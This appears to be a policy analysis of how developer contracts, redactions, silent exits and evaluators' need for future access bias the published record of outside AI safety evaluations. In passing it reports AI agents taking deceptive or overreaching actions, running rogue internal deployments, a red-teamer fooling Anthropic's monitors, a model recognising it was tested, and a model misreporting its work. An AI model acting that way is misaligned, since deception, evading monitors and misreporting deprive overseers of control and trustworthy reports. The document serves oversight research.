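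The US government has been more forthcoming about models that it can test without the developer's cooperation. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a long evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found that they lagged behind American models in performance and security. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the center needed no permission. Similarly, the three reports that METR marks as having no company involvement all concern Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen.

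Someone who read only the government's published evaluations could easily judge Chinese models too harshly compared with American ones, even if the DeepSeek findings are entirely correct. The public learns about problems in an American company's unreleased model through an agreement with that company, but no such agreement is needed to report problems in a downloadable Chinese model.

### The Frontier Risk Report and the silent exit

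METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, a pooled report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is about "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run inside a company without any human's knowledge or permission. It is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, a law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) divides the question into what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' defences would stop them. To measure ability, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. To judge whether agents would attempt harm, it collected incidents in which they had deceived people or exceeded their instructions. Some incidents came from system cards, some from METR's own tests, and some from companies' private reports. A pooled report can therefore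 reveal cases that a company might not have announced alone.

METR found it plausible that agents inside the companies had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. On hard tasks, agents "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish or appear to finish. METR also found that agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. But it expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible in the coming months.

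Despite the pooling, METR openly names Anthropic in an unflattering result. One METR researcher spent weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and managed to disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can with a model that reasons in writing.

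Readers learn much less about any one company when a finding doesn't name the companies involved. Suppose readers think each of the four companies has an independent 30% chance of having a badly flawed monitoring system, and they learn from the report only that at least one of them has. The chance for any particular company rises to just 39%. If the report named one company, its chance would rise to 100%. The unnamed finding is little help to a customer choosing between the four, although it may give a legislator nearly everything they need to decide whether the industry needs rules. METR's private reports to the companies contain the details for each one.

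METR also offered a silent exit, which lets a participant leave the assessment without the public learning that it took part. The argument for this is that a cautious company may not join if leaving would attract press coverage, because it doesn't know what the evaluators will find and this was the first exercise of its kind. A company that joins at least gives the evaluators a chance to look, and may learn something it can fix. It may also stay to the end once it sees that it can accept the report.

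When companies can leave silently, the public report can mislead readers. Suppose six companies join, three of them have weak monitoring, and two of those three leave. The report would then cover four companies, one of which has weak monitoring, so readers would see a rate of one in four when the true rate was one in two. They couldn't correct for this, because the report would look the same if only four companies had joined. An agreement that allows silent exits therefore creates the kind of uncertainty that Dye described.

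The list of four names shows that these companies gave METR access and stayed to the end. It doesn't show whether another company joined and left, refused an invitation or never received one. The absence of xAI or Amazon, for example, is not evidence of a bad result. METR also publicly named Amazon as a partner, which would have been odd if it were keeping Amazon's withdrawal from this exercise secret.

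Even if a company did leave, much of METR's report would stand. The finding that agents plausibly could start a rogue deployment rests on what METR saw at the four companies that stayed, and worse results from a company that left would only have added to the concern. But METR's conclusion that agents couldn't withstand a determined effort to shut them down applies only to those four, and a company with weaker defences might have been an exception. The report's alarming findings are therefore more reliable than its reassuring ones as statements about the industry.

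### Tests that ended without a conclusion

An evaluator can also begin a test and decide that it can't reach a verdict. This happened with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. According to the system card, Apollo Research tested early versions of the model and found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But the model's output very often showed that it had recognised it was being tested. Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about how the model would behave otherwise, and it gave no formal assessment.

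Anthropic could have left Apollo out of the card, and few people would have noticed. Because Anthropic included it, readers know that an outside test took place and why it produced no verdict. The reason is itself informative, because good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if a model can tell when it is being tested. This applies to the developer's own tests as much as to Apollo's.

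Tests that end like this could distort the record even if every developer is as open as Anthropic was. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 engagements would give adverse results if completed. Suppose evaluators abandon 20 of the 100 because the model notices the tests too often, and 10 of those 20 would have given adverse results. The remaining 80 include 20 adverse results, so the published share falls from 30% to 25% without anyone hiding a result, because the models that are hardest to test have dropped out. Readers can allow for this if the evaluators announce that they stopped, but otherwise they can't tell an abandoned test from a suppressed one.

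Evaluators may also give up because they have too little time or access, in which case the developer is partly responsible. Apollo's narrowed pilot at OpenAI could end this way, although Apollo may explain the pilot's limits publicly.

### When there was probably no test to report

Gaps in what an evaluator publishes often arise simply because it was too busy. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes a statement from METR that it and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced". METR was struggling to build benchmarks quickly enough and to carry out all the evaluations that companies and governments were requesting. An evaluator that has to turn down requests will leave some important models untested, even if nobody pressures it to do so.

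METR's list of evaluation reports has two long gaps that this could help to explain. After the March 2023 report on GPT-4 and Claude, the next one done with a developer came almost 17 months later, in August 2024. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that its top priority was developing the science of evaluations and that it didn't yet have formal arrangements for access with developers. The second gap ran from November 2025 to June 2026, while METR was working on the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR has since argued that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for judging the risk from misaligned AI than a check on one model at release. One would expect an evaluator with this view to publish fewer reports on single models.

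These explanations are plausible, but outsiders cannot check them because METR's list includes the reports it published and not the engagements it began.

Announcements made before the results are known help more, because readers can then notice if no report appears, much as they can with an entry in a public register. When Anthropic described its new arrangements in October 2026, it named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and said it was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

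## Findings published only with the developer's consent

When an evaluator publishes a report, its contract has usually given the developer some control over the contents. Some forms of control can distort the public record much more than others.

### What a developer can stop

A developer with a veto can block a whole report or remove any finding from it, for any reason, and readers see no sign of the veto unless they already know about the engagement. Even an unused veto can affect what is published, because an evaluator that needs the developer's consent may accept edits it would otherwise refuse rather than publish nothing.

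A developer with a right to redact can remove material from a report but can't block its publication. How much it can remove depends on the permitted grounds. If it can redact only trade secrets, most adverse findings should remain, since a rival gains little from learning that a model often lies to its graders. If it can redact any non-public information, it can remove almost everything the evaluator learned inside the company. Unless the evaluator is allowed to mark the redactions, readers may not realize that anything is missing.

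Advance notice only lets the developer see the report early. The company can use the time to fix a flaw, correct an error or prepare a reply. It can also try to persuade the evaluator to drop a finding, and if it succeeds, readers can't tell whether the evaluator corrected a mistake or gave in. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors provide for "responsible disclosure periods". The term usually means a delay in which a company can repair a flaw before others hear of it, which biases the record only until the delay ends.

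A contract can also ban publishing a whole class of results, such as everything about models the company uses only internally, so nobody has to decide whether a particular result is unwelcome. Readers who know about the ban know what kind of results are missing, but they may not know how many.

### OpenAI's contract excerpts

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with the outside organisations that test its models before release. Under one agreement, the evaluator may use its work for research and academic publication, provided the use is not commercial. The evaluator must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without prior written permission, and must submit the text to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing" before publishing it.

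The last condition lets OpenAI veto publication. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The clause doesn't limit it to those grounds, although another part of the contract might. Accuracy is also a broad ground, because a developer and an evaluator can honestly disagree about whether a model "deceived" its user or merely made a mistake.

The definition of confidential information includes OpenAI's "Non-Public Models", everything those models write, and any work the evaluator produced by using them, so the evaluator's own results count as OpenAI's confidential information. A model is non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. An evaluator that tests a model in June can therefore publish in September if OpenAI releases the model in August.

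But the definition also covers "versions and snapshots" of models. Outside teams often test early checkpoints or versions without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI usually releases neither. On a strict reading, results about those versions stay confidential even when the finished product is on sale. OpenAI has allowed METR, Apollo Research and Irregular to publish reports, but they had no right to publish without its agreement.

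Another excerpt also makes the terms of the agreement confidential. An evaluator bound by it can't tell readers whether the developer can veto publication, which they need to know to interpret a lack of published findings. OpenAI has relaxed this in practice. It published the excerpts itself, and METR has been able to say when a report needed OpenAI's approval.

In a further excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after a disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. If the limit applies to test results, a finding from the tests of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 would become publishable in the summer of 2027, too late for anyone deciding whether to use or regulate that model. A developer might also argue that what an unreleased model can do is a trade secret, in which case the two-year limit wouldn't apply.

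The same excerpt also has some less restrictive terms. Evaluators may include results from the generally available version of a model in non-commercial research without OpenAI's approval. They may also disclose what a law or court order requires, provided they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A regulator with legal powers could therefore obtain findings that are unavailable to journalists.

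The evaluator is the "Supplier" in some of these passages and the "Receiving Party" in another, so the passages probably come from different contracts. A contract that requires the evaluator to get written approval may therefore not include the two-year limit.

### How a finding can vanish without an objection

Suppose an evaluator finds that a checkpoint gives a novice real help in making a pathogen, and the developer retrains the model and releases a safer version. The dangerous checkpoint is never released, so the result stays confidential no matter when the evaluator proposes to publish, even though the developer hasn't objected. The evaluator could ask for permission, but once the problem is fixed, neither side has much reason to seek or grant it.

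Allowing evaluators to publish findings only about released versions can bias the record a good deal. Suppose evaluators test 100 model versions and get adverse results for 30. Developers retrain 20 of those 30 before release. They also replace 10 of the 70 versions that had favourable results, for unrelated reasons such as speed or cost. The public then sees 60 favourable results and 10 adverse ones. The adverse share is 14%, less than half the true 30%, even though no developer has refused a request to publish.

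The ban on publishing Transluce's results on internal-only models could work the same way. It merely leaves a gap in coverage if OpenAI keeps models internal for reasons unrelated to the test results. But if OpenAI keeps a model internal because testers found it dangerous, the results determine whether they can be published, and the ban creates publication bias.

A customer choosing a product loses little by this, because the 70 published results describe the versions on sale. But people who want to know how often training produces a dangerous model, or which models companies are running internally, are missing relevant results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* was about the harm that internal models can do without being released. The four companies in that report let METR publish findings that drew on tests of internal models, so a developer can protect its secrets without banning all such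 results.

### The embedded agreements of late 2026

The agreements that put evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic give them more freedom to describe what they had to leave out.

| Engagement | What the developer can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can tell readers about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | All results on internal-only models; intellectual property and other non-public information | Which access it requested and OpenAI refused; whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
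| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions; what employees say, unless confirmed | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions; which questions it couldn't assess |
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything; whether findings depended significantly on it |

As the last column shows, METR may say whether Anthropic used its right to redact at all, so it can also tell readers when a report is complete. Transluce has announced only that it may speak up if restrictions "meaningfully impacted" its conclusions. Readers may never hear of smaller redactions, which could add up.

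Transluce says OpenAI has a right to "request" redactions, which suggests that Transluce can refuse. If the two disagree, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI and then to OpenAI's executives or the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board. Transluce may also approach the committee directly and calls it independent, but every stage of the appeal is within OpenAI's own governance.

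Apollo's agreement is the only one of the three with an announced limit on the developer's reasons for redacting. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This rules out the most blatant suppression but probably does less against subtler kinds, because the evidence for an unfavourable finding about a company's training is nearly always confidential as well. OpenAI can then truthfully cite confidentiality for a redaction it also wants because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo's right to explain how each redaction affected its conclusions is better protection, since nobody has to prove a motive.

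Apollo is also restricted in publishing what OpenAI's staff tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for part of a training run. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

There is a good case for such a rule, because an engineer may be misinformed and a formal statement commits the company in a way that a casual remark doesn't. But a company will confirm flattering remarks more readily than damaging ones. Suppose staff make five remarks of each kind, none of which Apollo can verify, and OpenAI attests to all five flattering ones but only two of the damaging ones. The report then contains five favourable statements and two unfavourable ones. If it also records the three refusals, readers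 who notice them can guess that the missing remarks were unfavourable. As in Grossman's apple argument, they can infer this because they know that Apollo asked OpenAI to confirm the remarks.

The rule doesn't help if employees say nothing to assessors. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people and can obtain formal statements about things they learned informally. Even so, an employee with bad news may not want the company to know they shared it.

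Apollo soon used its right to describe the limits of its work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope to be "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Readers can't easily tell who is right, but they heard about the dispute less than three weeks after the pilot was announced and long before any report was due. If the contract's terms had been secret, they might have received a thin report without learning why.

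OpenAI's agreements with METR and Goodfire involve selection at an earlier stage. METR is to look for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that METR sets its own priorities within the selected run and the agreed access. This makes it harder for OpenAI to steer METR away from a problem in that run, but the first phase doesn't cover other runs. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it has promised to publish some lessons as the work goes on. Readers can't judge whether the published findings are typical unless they know how many there were in total.

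### GPT-5

Some evaluators have publicly disclosed what they removed at a developer's request. These removals are probably not typical, because evaluators can't disclose the ones they have no right to mention. The three best-documented cases all come from METR, which regularly reports such removals.

The mildest case involved METR's report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in an online discussion. METR had removed details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist", a set of statements about the model's development that it had asked OpenAI to confirm. It had also cut some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report it sent to OpenAI on 1 August 2025, shortly before the launch. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought the review was reasonable for a public report that METR hadn't intended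 as formal oversight.

Sato's assurance deserves some weight, since METR had seen both versions and chose to publish the list. But redactions can leave a conclusion unchanged and still make it harder to check. For example, "We did not train the model to hide its reasoning" is a much stronger statement than "we are not aware of having done so", and a reader who knows only that OpenAI gave an assurance can't tell which it was. Longer extracts would have let other researchers judge whether METR had interpreted the model's reasoning correctly. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep those private, because rivals can use a model's reasoning to train their own models, but that reason is much weaker for the checklist.

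### The gpt-oss review

Only one reference was removed from METR's review of OpenAI's work on its downloadable model, gpt-oss, but it concerned an important point. METR had made 17 recommendations about OpenAI's worst-case tests and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17. By METR's count, OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and only partly addressed the sixth, which was to set clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached "High" capability, the level of danger OpenAI was testing for.

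METR's original text on that sixth recommendation mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers the contents of drafts confidential. METR complied, disclosed the edit in a footnote, and said that its conclusions hadn't changed.

The conclusion survived the edit, so readers can still learn that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria, and that it told METR it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks without revealing them. They can't learn how the draft differed. The edit could have hidden something embarrassing to OpenAI, if the draft contained a threshold that OpenAI later deleted, or something to its credit, if the draft was even vaguer than the final paper.

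A general rule that drafts are private is easy to defend, because authors need to be able to change their minds without explaining every deleted sentence. It is harder to see how METR's remark would have helped a rival or an attacker, and OpenAI mentioned neither in its stated reason. The public lost some evidence about how OpenAI had responded to the one urgent request it hadn't fully met.

OpenAI had also limited the review before METR wrote anything. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risks and better ways to measure dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the model's weights at all. An earlier version of the guidelines included recommendations about safeguards, but the final one didn't. These limits may have kept a short project manageable, but they also ruled out some unwelcome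 conclusions in advance, so OpenAI had no need to remove them.

### Anthropic's research speed

The largest known removal is from METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

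METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR also guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

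METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its main conclusions about risk. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

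Anthropic doesn't seem to have used redactions to soften METR's verdict. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic allowed METR to publish both this criticism and METR's view that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, which are the passages a developer using redactions to hide bad news would have removed first.

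The damage is to readers' ability to check the conclusions. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points where other experts would be most likely to disagree. For example, METR found no bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further. That is perhaps its most important conclusion for anyone trying to forecast what comes next, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic made redactions there. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.)

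Investors can accept an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts without seeing every invoice because auditors work to settled standards, and two competent firms should reach much the same result. Readers have less reason to accept METR's opinion in this way if, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the study of how humans might lose control of AI has no comparable standards. Researchers don't agree on how to measure whether a model would try to escape control, and it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the existing tests. Cotra thinks the field can't develop standards while it relies on judgements that outsiders can't examine. This seems right for now, though the objection weakens as methods improve. Anthropic itself says it wants evaluators to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions", but most of the best evidence was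 missing in this case.

A report can also lack evidence without any redactions, so counting redactions can make an incomplete report look complete. Earlier in 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and discussed the redactions Anthropic made for the public version. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR later noted that another Anthropic report contained no specific redactions to comment on, even though the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

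Anthropic's argument about rivals is stronger than it may first appear, because someone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast should not want every developer to learn how Anthropic doubled its pace. But if METR had found no acceleration, the evidence would have contained fewer useful secrets, and there would have been less reason to remove it. Alarming reports about the speed of research will therefore tend to be published with less supporting evidence than reassuring ones, and sceptics will find them easier to dismiss. This is a form of publication bias that affects the evidence even when every conclusion is published.

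The argument also leaves open who else may see the evidence. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the business, innovation, science and trade committee of the UK House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full version of METR's report. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, writing that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding the information makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

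White's two reasons are difficult to separate, because withholding facts that would help a rival catch up also protects Anthropic's business. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would have made the same redactions for safety alone. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity may justify keeping the material from the public but doesn't prevent a company from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. That is a good answer to White, since members of Parliament don't build AI models. Anthropic could still object that every extra copy makes a leak more likely, but the strength of that objection depends on how securely the committee can hold the document. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

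## Dependence on future access and self-censorship by evaluators

An evaluator that is free to publish a finding may still leave it out because it will want the developer's cooperation again next year. This incentive can exist even when the contract has generous publication terms, and readers see no redactions that would alert them to the omission.

### What an evaluator stands to lose

A small model shows when the incentive outweighs the reasons to publish. Suppose an evaluator expects one engagement a year with a developer and values each at *A*. Part of that value may be a fee, but access also brings data that few outsiders see and a chance to get problems fixed. The evaluator counts next year's access at only a fraction δ of this year's (δ is the discount factor), partly because the relationship might end anyway. It counts the following year's at δ², and so on. All its future access is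 therefore worth

*V* = δ*A* + δ²*A* + δ³*A* + … = δ*A* / (1 − δ)

If *A* is 1 and δ is 0.8, *V* is 4, or four times the value of a single engagement.

If the evaluator has an adverse finding, publishing it brings a benefit *b*, such as warning the public or earning the respect of other researchers, but adds Δ*p* to the chance that the developer ends the relationship for good. The evaluator publishes if *b* is at least Δ*p* × *V*. If Δ*p* is 0.3, the expected loss is 1.2, so a benefit of 1 isn't enough.

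Keeping quiet is risky too, because an employee might leak the finding or an accident might reveal it. If the concealment has a 0.1 chance of being exposed, and the evaluator would lose 3 if it were, the expected loss from silence is 0.3. Publishing avoids that loss and also brings the benefit of 1. The total, 1.3, is more than 1.2, so the evaluator publishes. The numbers are invented, but even a modest chance of exposure can change the decision in this way.

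A public-spirited evaluator can reach the same answer as a selfish one, because *A* includes the good it could do with future access. It may reason that keeping quiet about a modest problem now will let it catch a catastrophic one later. That is sometimes true, but the evaluator could use the same argument to stay quiet every year.

An evaluator can censor itself without any threat from the developer, because Δ*p* is only the evaluator's estimate of the added risk of losing access. If the real added risk is 0.05, the expected loss from publishing is 0.2, but an evaluator that believes the risk is 0.3 will still withhold its results and never learn that its estimate was too high.

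Both *b* and Δ*p* probably rise with the seriousness of the finding, and they needn't rise at the same speed. Here are three invented findings, leaving out the risk of exposure:

| Finding | Benefit of publishing (*b*) | Added risk of losing access (Δ*p*) | Expected loss | Does the evaluator publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Middling | 1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | No |
| Grave | 5 | 0.6 | 2.4 | Yes |

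An evaluator can publish a serious finding at considerable risk to itself and still leave a moderate one unreported. A few damaging reports therefore don't prove that an evaluator publishes everything it finds.

An evaluator's expected loss is larger when its relationship with the developer is deeper and longer. If δ is 0.9 instead of 0.8, *V* rises from 4 to 9 and the expected loss on the middling finding rises from 1.2 to 2.7. An evaluator working inside a developer will probably discover more than an evaluator with a week's access to a chat window, but it also has more to lose.

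A developer can also punish an evaluator without ending the relationship, for example by answering questions slowly or offering a narrower project next time. In the model, a 60% chance of permanently losing half the access carries the same expected loss as a 30% chance of losing all of it. Outsiders are much less likely to notice the partial loss, and the developer can usually find an innocent explanation.

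### Several developers, rival evaluators and unpaid work

Working with several developers makes an evaluator less dependent on each one. Suppose the same total access comes in equal parts from four developers, so each relationship is worth 1 instead of 4. The expected loss from offending one developer is then 0.3, so the evaluator publishes easily.

This protection weakens if the report also makes the other developers wary of the evaluator. If the probability of dropping the evaluator rises by 0.1 for each of the other three, the expected loss rises to 0.6. If each reacts as strongly as the developer in the report, the expected loss returns to 1.2. However, the developers are competitors and might not mind an evaluator that has embarrassed a rival.

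METR has worked with five developers, about as many as an evaluator of the most advanced models can hope for. An evaluator with one large client is in a weaker position. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that smaller auditors may feel more pressure to keep a large client because it provides a larger share of their revenue. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients.

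Rivals can make an evaluator more or less likely to publish. If a developer can easily replace a troublesome evaluator, Δ*p* might rise from 0.3 to 0.5. The expected loss from publishing is then 2, and the evaluator stays silent even after accounting for the risk of exposure. But if a rival is likely to test the same model and find the same problem, the chance of exposure might rise from 0.1 to 0.4. The expected loss from staying silent is then 1.2, which brings the total value of publishing to 2.2, and the evaluator publishes. Having more evaluators therefore helps most when several test the same model, and least when the developer picks one of them.

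Refusing payment removes the fee from *A* but leaves the rest. If the fee made up 40% of the value of an engagement, refusing it cuts the expected loss from 1.2 to 0.72, which is less than the benefit of 1, so the evaluator publishes. If the fee made up only 10%, the loss falls to 1.08, and the evaluator still doesn't publish. The second case may be more realistic for an organisation whose research depends on access to unreleased models.

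METR has made a similar point about itself. In an appeal for donations, it said it had never accepted payment from leading AI developers for running evaluations, but was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". It uses developers' models for free and accepts donations from individual employees of AI companies, though it excludes senior decision-makers and keeps these donations below half of its funding.

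### The comparison with credit ratings

Credit rating agencies faced a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis. They graded bonds and other securities by how likely they were to be repaid, and the bank that issued a security paid for its rating. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that failed to get the top grade, AAA, from one agency would go to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings, investors relied on those ratings, and the securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed. Kalkar and colleagues see the same danger when AI developers choose and pay their own evaluators, who then have reason to be lenient to win repeat business.

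*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models two conflicts that can inflate credit ratings. An agency may understate risk to attract business, and an issuer may buy only the most favourable ratings. In the model, agencies are more prone to inflate ratings when more investors take them at face value, or when the agencies expect less damage to their reputations.

An issuer's conflict of interest can bias the record even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency independently has a 50% chance of rating a borderline bond AAA. An issuer that asks two agencies and shows investors only the better rating has a 75% chance of showing a AAA, or nearly 88% if it asks three. An AI developer could bias the record in the same way by inviting three evaluators and describing only the most favourable test in its system card.

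Competition between agencies may make matters worse. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, model the trade-off between reputation and fees and find that competing agencies are more prone to inflate ratings than a monopolist. This corresponds to the case above in which rivals make an evaluator easier to replace, so having more AI evaluators may not by itself produce franker reports.

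The rating agencies argued in their defence that inflating ratings would put their reputations at too much risk. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, examined that defence in a formal model and found that it works only under certain conditions. The access model suggests this is because a reputation keeps an evaluator honest only if the evaluator expects to lose more from damaging it than from annoying the developer, which depends on how likely readers are to find out.

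Readers may be less likely to discover a misleading evaluation of an AI model than a misleading bond rating. A badly overrated bond eventually defaults, which shows that the rating was wrong. A finding about an unreleased model may never become public, especially if the developer retrains the model before anyone else uses it. Banks also usually needed a rating from some agency to attract investors, but most developers can release a model without outside testing. If an evaluator asks for too much, the developer may therefore choose to have no evaluator.

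Other differences favour the AI evaluators. Several are nonprofits whose donors want frank results, and their published reports, unlike a letter grade, usually contain reasoning and evidence that other researchers can criticise. The history of credit ratings makes the repeat-access incentive plausible, but it doesn't show how often AI evaluators give in to it.

### What counts as self-censorship

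An evaluator censors itself when it withholds or softens a finding, without being asked to, because it fears the developer's reaction. It must have been free to publish the finding, and it would have done so if the developer's reaction hadn't mattered. The second condition is harder to establish because it concerns what the evaluator would have done in different circumstances. Often only the evaluator knows this, and sometimes even the evaluator may not.

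Transluce won't be censoring itself if it says nothing about OpenAI's internal-only models, because its contract forbids it to publish those results. But contract terms can also lead to self-censorship. An evaluator that expects a developer to strike out a paragraph during review may never write it, and can then truthfully tell readers that the developer removed nothing.

Scientific caution is harder to tell apart from self-censorship, since a careful evaluator should drop claims it can't support. METR published a note in August 2025 about the trade-offs in communicating surprising or nuanced findings, and those trade-offs would exist even if no developer complained. A useful test is whether the evaluator requires equally strong evidence for flattering and unflattering claims.

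Suppose an evaluator has 20 favourable claims and 20 adverse ones, and its confidence in each set is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. It publishes favourable claims if it is at least 70% confident, but requires 90% for adverse ones because they are more likely to cause a dispute. It will publish 12 favourable claims and 4 adverse ones, so the adverse share is 25% instead of the 50% that a single threshold would give. The evaluator could defend every omission as caution, because each omitted adverse claim was uncertain. Someone would have to compare the two sets to see the bias.

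An evaluator may also withhold hazardous details, such as the steps by which a model helped with a dangerous virus. It can usually omit those steps and still report that the model provided real help. If it omits that finding too, public safety is a much weaker justification, and fear of angering the developer becomes a better explanation.

The definition is harder to apply to an evaluator's choice of topic. An evaluator that never asks whether managers overruled their safety team has no finding to withhold, so it isn't censoring itself in the strict sense, even if it avoided the question out of fear. Readers still don't learn the answer. But evaluators also skip topics because they lack money or expertise, or because the question didn't occur to them. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, who often belong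 to the same social circles and think about AI risk in similar ways, and so can overlook the same questions without being afraid to ask them.

When an evaluator softens its tone, there is at least a reported finding to compare with the wording. Suppose a model claims to have run tests that it never ran. An evaluator might write that the model "deceived its user" or that it "gave an inaccurate account of its work". The milder wording is self-censorship if the evaluator believes the stronger wording and can support it but worries about the developer's reaction, and ordinary caution if the evaluator doubts that the model intended to deceive. The choice matters most in a summary, which is all that many journalists and legislators will read.

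Delaying a finding can also be self-censorship, even if the evaluator eventually publishes it. An evaluator that discovers a flaw in a model's safeguards just before launch has good reason to wait while the developer repairs it. But if the evaluator waits another month to spare the developer bad publicity, customers will rely on a product during that month that they might have avoided. Readers of the published reports can't distinguish the two kinds of delay unless the evaluator also says when it discovered the flaw.

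An evaluator may also withhold criticism. It might publish every test result but not its opinion that the developer was reckless to release the model, even though outsiders often want an expert's overall judgement more than the scores. This is self-censorship if the evaluator had already formed that opinion and withheld it to stay on good terms with the developer. When METR reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, it didn't assess whether the company should release the model's weights. It was following limits OpenAI had set, so the omission was closer to a contractual restriction than to self-censorship.

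### METR's account of its own restraint

The best direct evidence comes from METR. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR said that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies. It said this had affected both the design of the exercise, such as the silent exit, and smaller judgement calls, such as setting "a relatively high bar" for which redactions to contest.

If an evaluator stops arguing against a redaction because it will need access again, the result is similar to self-censorship, even though the company asked for the redaction. METR mentioned redactions in the report only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and that the text doesn't note these removals. Readers can't tell how many details were removed, but losing them probably made the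 report less vivid rather than less accurate, since METR kept the claims.

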